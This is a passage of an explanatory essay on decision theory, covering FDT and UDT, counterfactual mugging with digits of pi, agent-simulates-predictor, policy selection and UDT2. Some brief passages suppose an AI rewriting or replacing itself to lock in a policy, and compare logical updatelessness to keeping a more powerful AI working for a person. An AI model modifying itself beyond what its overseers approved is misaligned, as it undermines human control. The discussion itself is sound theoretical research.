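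Vaniver and Demski both pointed out that any rule for picking the best option produces sudden switches. Someone comparing two hotels may change her mind when one raises its price by a penny, but she is almost indifferent between them at that point. The comparison is fair only if the values of the agent's options also change gradually. If dependence comes in degrees, r − s can rise smoothly from zero, and the agent in the twin's dilemma is likewise indifferent when r − s passes 0.001. But if two systems either share a node or do not, r − s can leap from 0 to 1, and defecting goes from $1,000 better than cooperating to $999,000 worse. An agent can smooth out the leap by weighting the graphs if it is unsure which one is correct, but not if it knows every physical detail and accepts an all-or-nothing rule for sharing nodes.

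### How far the objection reaches UDT

Dai's theory has an advantage here because it starts from source code S and a list of world-programs. Whether a given program calls S on input X is a mathematical question, so there is no physical system to interpret. When conditioning, the agent needs only the probability of each execution history given S's output, and does not have to decide whether a predictor "really" runs S. That probability can change gradually as the predictor becomes less like S. A program that always returned the opposite of S's answer would be as informative as a perfect copy.

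MacAskill's objection also applies to UDT at the step Dai left open, where someone has to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs. Saying that our universe is P1, and that a certain chip is where P1 calls S, requires interpreting a physical system. Engineers who built an AI and loaded S onto the chip have good reasons for their interpretation. Nobody has comparable reasons for interpreting a human brain as running a particular program, so for human choosers the objection applies to UDT about as strongly as to FDT.

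The argument was still going on in July 2026, when *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replied to a new critique of FDT by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The reply granted that FDT may be under-defined, but argued that well-defined variants can be built that achieve what FDT was meant to achieve.

### Two designers with hidden source code

Long before Kollin's post, Dai doubted that logical correlation would lead two separately designed agents to cooperate. He proposed a test case in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Omega asks two people, both at least as skilled as Yudkowsky and Nesov, to each design an AI. Each AI first faces problems such as Newcomb's and counterfactual mugging on its own. The two AIs then play a single prisoner's dilemma against each other without seeing each other's source code. Each designer's reward is their AI's total score.

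Dai did not think it irrational for two people to defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. He thought two people who would defect should build AIs that also defect, even if this meant adding a special exception to an otherwise timeless or updateless algorithm. He regarded such exceptions as a sign that something was wrong with the theory, and asked what the right solution was.

Yudkowsky replied that Dai was contradicting himself. Dai had called the designers' decisions logically independent, yet he had applied one argument to all of them to predict that they would all defect. Yudkowsky thought the decisions were physically independent but logically very dependent. He said that a timeless agent cooperates if and only if choosing "cooperate" makes the other agent's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs, which is the test on r − s in words. Sharing the agent's theory is therefore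 not enough to make it cooperate.

Dai doubted that the difference would be large enough. He expected that Yudkowsky's reasoning would not convince some designers, and imagined himself as one of them, pretending to agree and then secretly building an AI that defects. Suppose a fraction f of AIs cooperate and the rest defect. With the payoffs from the FDT paper, a cooperator averages f × $1,000,000, and a defector averages $1,000 more, whatever f is. Dai asked why he should change his mind instead of winning. Yudkowsky's answer has to be that a designer who reasons his way to defection is probably not the only one, so f would be lower if he did. That is plausible for designers who think alike, but much less plausible for a designer whose reasoning is unusual.

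Dai and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how common timeless reasoners would be among unfamiliar agents. Dai argued that evolution would not produce them, that few designers elsewhere in the universe would therefore build timeless AIs, and that a timeless AI should probably defect against an AI of alien origin. The proportion of timeless AIs needed to justify cooperation, f, depends on the payoffs. If timeless AIs all choose alike and everyone else always defects, f must exceed 0.1% with the FDT paper's payoffs and one third with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. Yudkowsky agreed about evolution but expected many different starting points to lead to the same theory, and thought the AIs themselves should calculate the proportion.

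He also pointed out that if the first three meetings between AIs from different stars ended in mutual cooperation, Dai would expect the same of the next. Nothing physical connects the meetings, so the correlation must be logical. An agent that conditions on its output could use this evidence directly. For an agent that intervenes, the evidence fits Kollin's graph, which has separate nodes below a common influence, just as well, and on that graph it gives no reason to cooperate. Dai found the subject hard to think about and wondered whether anyone could make sense of such problems without a good formal theory of logical correlation.

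## Uncertainty about mathematical facts

In both UDT and FDT, an agent evaluates its options using probabilities that it has not updated on its current observation. But an agent also learns mathematical facts by calculating, and neither theory settles whether the agent should set those facts aside too.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up to Nesov's problem, replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Because the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 for an even digit.

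Let c be the agent's credence that the digit is odd, and assume that Omega predicts perfectly. Refusing is worth nothing, and paying is worth c × $10,000 − (1 − c) × $100.

- Before the agent has done any calculation, c is 1/2 and paying is worth $4,950.
- If a partial calculation leaves it 98% sure that the digit is even, paying is worth $102.
- Once it has computed the digit, c is zero and paying loses $100.

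The agent should therefore pay if c is above 1/101 (about 1%). Whether it pays depends on how much of the calculation it has done by the time it scores its options.

The post rejects the intuitive objection that a coin could have landed either way, whereas the digit could not have been odd. It suggests treating the digit's position as random, since Omega could have asked about the 10,001st digit, which is 5. This works if Omega picks the position by chance, because the agent is then uncertain about an ordinary fact. It does not help if Omega was always going to use the 10,000th digit.

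How Omega picks its calculation also affects the agent's starting credence. If Omega searched for a digit it knew to be even, it could take $100 from every agent willing to pay, but the problem stipulates that it doesn't do this. A commenter on *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* points out that Omega might instead use the first digit of an enormous power, where low digits are more common. The chance of an odd digit would then be about 61%. With these payoffs, the advice is the same at 61% as at 50%, and the hard case is still the agent that has finished the calculation.

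### Why neither rule gives an answer

In Dai's program for the ordinary coin, heads and tails are two separate runs, and each keeps a weight of one half whatever the agent sees. With a digit of pi, there is only one run, in which the program calculates the digit and then either has Omega ask for the $100 or looks up Omega's prediction. Any weight on the branch that doesn't run has to come from the mathematical intuition subroutine.

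If the subroutine has not worked out the digit, it can give each branch a weight of one half, and the agent pays. If it has, it gives all the weight to the even branch, and the agent refuses. Dai's description allows both because it does not specify how the subroutine works.

UDT1.1 has the same problem. It scores whole policies before looking at its input, but the subroutine can calculate a digit of pi without any input. If it does, the policy "pay on hearing that the digit is even" scores −$100 before Omega says anything.

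In FDT, the probability distribution P includes credences about mathematical statements, but equation (4) does not limit how much calculation goes into them. Intervening on the agent's output does not change its credence about the digit of pi, because the digit does not depend on that output. An FDT agent pays if P still gives an odd digit a probability above 1/101. FDT does not include the further views about logical prior probability that MIRI's researchers tended to hold, so two people can accept equation (4) and still disagree about whether to pay.

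### The argument for a fixed logical prior

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying even after the calculation. Suppose an AI must write a successor before it has the resources to compute the digit. The successor will face Omega with enough computing power to do so, and the original AI will receive the winnings. The AI's only decision is whether the successor pays, which is equivalent to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should accept, so it writes a successor that pays even when the successor can prove that the digit is even.

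An AI that would refuse after doing the calculation itself therefore has a reason to replace itself, which is the kind of inconsistency UDT was meant to remove. Avoiding it seems to require a *logical prior*, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent adopts at the start and keeps using no matter how much it calculates.

Dai had posed a version with higher stakes. Omega uses a digit of pi to decide whether an AI that wants paperclips or one that wants staples will control the universe. The paperclip AI wins control and can make either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Had the digit been different, the staple AI would have chosen between 10^10 staples and 10^20 paperclips. Before calculating the digit, the paperclip AI would want both to make what the other values, since that gives it a one-half chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of 10^10. To follow that policy after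 calculating the digit, it has to fill the universe with staples for the sake of a world that it can prove is impossible.

The post presents this conclusion as startling, since it seems to commit an agent to bargains with worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. One commenter replied that a logical coin has to be hard to work out compared with simple facts about the agent. Nobody would have committed to paying if the "coin" were the statement that 1 equals 1, because everyone already knew the answer. This limits the bargains an agent must honour, but the limit depends on what the agent knew when it started.

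Dai's own objection, in the discussion of the earlier post, was that Omega's prediction has no objective answer. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done had it been even. Dai asked how Omega could do the same for a world in which 1 was even, and concluded that neither case has an objective answer, because the result depends on how Omega's program handles the supposition. An agent that knew Omega's program would want to rewrite its own code to suit it, so whatever algorithm an agent used, it would want to change that algorithm in at least one such problem.

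Omega can avoid this difficulty by asking only what the agent would do if *told* that the digit is even, because Omega can run the agent's program on that input. But an agent that checks the digit would catch the lie. In the post's solution, Omega edits a copy of the agent's code so that its test of the digit gives the opposite answer. Dai noticed that the agent would then be unsure whether it was the original or the edited copy. A result of "even" could mean that the digit is even or that Omega has tampered with the test, so the agent should act as if it does not know, and pay. This reason for paying does not require a logical prior.

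Nobody has found a satisfactory way to build such a prior. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt that gives each mathematical theory a "quality" equal to the probability that it passes a randomly chosen test of consistency. A statement's quality is the highest quality of any theory containing it. Some false statements can then be more plausible than others, but the method has trouble with the claim "if the digit were different, the agent would pay", which Omega must evaluate. Logical induction does not solve the problem either. MIRI noted that it gives reasonable probabilities to conjectures but does not show how to calculate expected utilities for inconsistent scenarios.

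### Agent simulates predictor

Extra computing power can also hurt an agent in Newcomb's problem. In Gary Drescher's *agent simulates predictor* case, the predictor has too little computing power to run the agent but can reason about its program in general terms. The agent has enough to run the predictor step by step, so it learns the forecast and treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed. Taking both boxes then brings $1,000 more whatever the forecast was. The predictor can foresee this reasoning without simulating the agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent unable to run the predictor might have won $1 million.

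*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* analyzes a formal version of Newcomb's problem. The agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The predictor searches only short proofs, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

1. Peano arithmetic can prove what the predictor will do by tracing its steps.
2. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, so it takes both.
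3. If the box is empty, the best result it can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it again takes both.
4. ZFC has short proofs of all this, so the predictor proves that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the box empty.

If the agent instead searches short proofs in ZFC and the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, the agent can prove that it will get the million if it takes one box, so it takes one box and gets the million. A commenter suggested that the agent in the failed case may be right to take both boxes, since its axioms cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. But the commenter still found it worrying that this agent proves that taking one box would bring nothing and does not prove that it would bring a million.

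Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar game, devised by Vladimir Slepnev, in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent simulates the person, predicts the 9 and writes 1. The person therefore gets $9 and the agent gets only $1, even though the agent is the better predictor.

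UDT and FDT can disagree in the agent-simulates-predictor problem. Suppose the agent has run the predictor and is certain that the forecast is "two boxes". Conditioning on an output cannot lower a probability of 1, so on Dai's approach taking one box is worth nothing and taking both is worth $1,000. An FDT agent whose graph has an arrow from her function to the forecast recalculates the forecast when she supposes a different output. If the predictor is perfect, she then values taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000, so she takes one.

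This advantage depends on the graph. The agent uses the forecast she has computed when she deliberates, so one could also argue for an arrow from the forecast to her function. Pearl's graphs normally contain no loops, so whoever draws the graph must omit one of the arrows, and FDT has no rule for choosing which. The theories don't differ in this way in the case of the digit of pi. Once an agent has ruled out a possibility by calculation, neither conditioning nor intervening can restore it, unless the calculated fact depends on the agent's output.

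### Choosing a policy early

A UDT agent could avoid the trap by choosing a policy before running the predictor. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, makes this precise using a logical inductor, whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve as it runs. An agent that will eventually run the inductor to stage n first pauses at a much earlier stage, f(n). If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n and n is a million, it pauses at about stage 20. It uses its beliefs at that stage to pick a policy, here a program that takes the later, better beliefs as input and returns an action.

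With a logical coin, the agent learns to choose a policy of paying as long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). In the agent simulates predictor problem, it learns to commit to taking one box, provided that f(n) is early enough for the predictor to work out the agent's policy. The agent can still compute the forecast afterwards, but its policy is to ignore the result.

The drawback is that the agent chooses using less informed beliefs. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because 17 × 19 is odd, and would have paid $10,000 had it been even. If the agent's early beliefs gave "even" a probability of 5%, paying had an expected value of $405, so the agent will pay even after calculating that the product is 323. A slower-growing f covers more logical coins, but it makes the agent accept stranger possibilities and take longer to reach sensible policies. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick"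 because it gives no guidance on choosing f.

The method can also fail when the agent knows too much from the start. In one of Demski's examples, a creator will run an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, which is bad for the agent but better than never existing. An agent that does not yet know whether it exists will choose to plant them, but one that starts out believing it exists has no such reason. The method also does not solve Troll Bridge, because f(n) keeps growing and the agent eventually finds the proof that crossing is bad.

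Demski's proposal supports Dai's side of the dispute over graphs in one respect, because it uses only conditioning. It gets something like a counterfactual by going back to an earlier stage, when the agent was still ignorant enough to take each option seriously. But each earlier stage gives a different answer, and Demski sees none as uniquely correct.

In the comments, Richard Ngo proposed adding an even earlier stage that chooses how the agent selects its policy. Demski preferred to respect human intuitions about what to ignore. An agent that ignores too much may give up control to beings that nobody thinks exist, while one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate. Martín Soto replied that Ngo's extra stage only moves the problem, because the earliest chooser is the least informed.

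### UDT2 and delegation to a later self

Dai had proposed a different remedy, UDT2, in January 2011. *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA* describes an agent that chooses both which program to become and how long to think first. It interrupts its intuition subroutine at intervals and asks, for every program T, what would follow if its own program S, on input X, turned into T at that moment. One of the options is to carry on thinking.

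How long an agent deliberates matters because someone may be predicting its deliberation. In one of Dai's variants of Newcomb's problem, Omega simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and predicts "one box" only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The agent can use 10^200 steps without penalty. UDT1 does badly because it deliberates for too long.

Dai designed UDT2 for the prisoner's dilemma in which a fast agent, B, works out the move of a slow agent, A, and then defects. Under UDT2, A could turn itself into a program K, which simulates the original agents and cooperates if and only if both turn into K within a time limit. If B discovers that A has done this, B can prove that A will defect unless B does the same. B therefore becomes K too, and both cooperate. Dai thought it plausible that A would choose K, but did not prove it, and he left out the details of how UDT2 handles the agent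 simulates predictor problem. Demski has said that policy selection probably solves no problem that UDT2 would get wrong. Policy selection's advantages are a precise definition and a setting, f, that controls how much the agent ignores.

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant explains why this is harder than ignoring a coin toss. In the standard models, an agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only from observation, so it can write out a complete policy for its later selves to follow without thinking. An agent that also learns mathematics will have smarter later selves. It cannot list a response to every theorem they might prove, so it has to hand control to a complicated program it does not understand. Garrabrant compares this to a person trying to keep a more powerful AI working on their behalf. Demski's method shows the difficulty, since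 the early agent locks in a policy that the later one has no general way to improve.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* reports growing doubt that an agent could ignore all its mathematical knowledge, rather than only the part that policy selection ignores. The doubt came from considering how a logical inductor that never sees proofs would handle a mathematical coin. Later work has sought partial solutions. According to the wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory*, five of a planned ten parts of the *UDT1.01* series, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, appeared in March and April 2024. The third part separates observations that an agent can plan for from those it cannot, and the fifth turns to logical inductors. The page also lists Demski's *Geometric UDT* from November 2025 and *Coherent Care* from February 2026.

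### Whether to respond to what one learns

Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that no general rule can determine which information an agent should act on. An agent that responds to what others do can choose the best reply, but others can exploit its willingness to respond. In the number game, an agent that resolved to write 9 before simulating anyone would do well against a person who knew this and wrote 1. If the person had also resolved to write 9, both would get nothing. Which resolution looks best depends on the agent's prior, and agents with different priors may make incompatible resolutions before they have thought enough to see the danger.

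Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn freely and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the past self must still decide which responses to allow before it knows which are safe. Yudkowsky's reply shows that knowledge need not harm an agent with a good policy, but not how the agent can find one. Soto also did not expect greater intelligence to solve the problem automatically, since smarter agents also get better at exploiting each other, just as improving at Go does not make it easier to beat a copy of oneself.

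One commenter proposed a compromise in which an agent updates on its calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would have no reason to avoid thinking and could still cooperate in many realistic cases. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose money when Omega used a logical coin, but expected such cases to be rare. Soto doubted that there is a clear distinction between calculation and observation, and that other agents would respect one.

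The mugging shows how unstable the line between observation and calculation can be. If the agent believes Omega's statement that the digit is even, it has made an observation, so it ignores the information and pays, but if it checks the digit, it has done a calculation, so it refuses. Before meeting Omega, it would therefore want to be an agent that does not check, which is the incentive against thinking that the compromise was supposed to remove. The compromise would also hurt a UDT agent more than an FDT agent with a suitable graph, because once a UDT agent has calculated a predictor's forecast, conditioning cannot change the forecast, and the agent takes both boxes.
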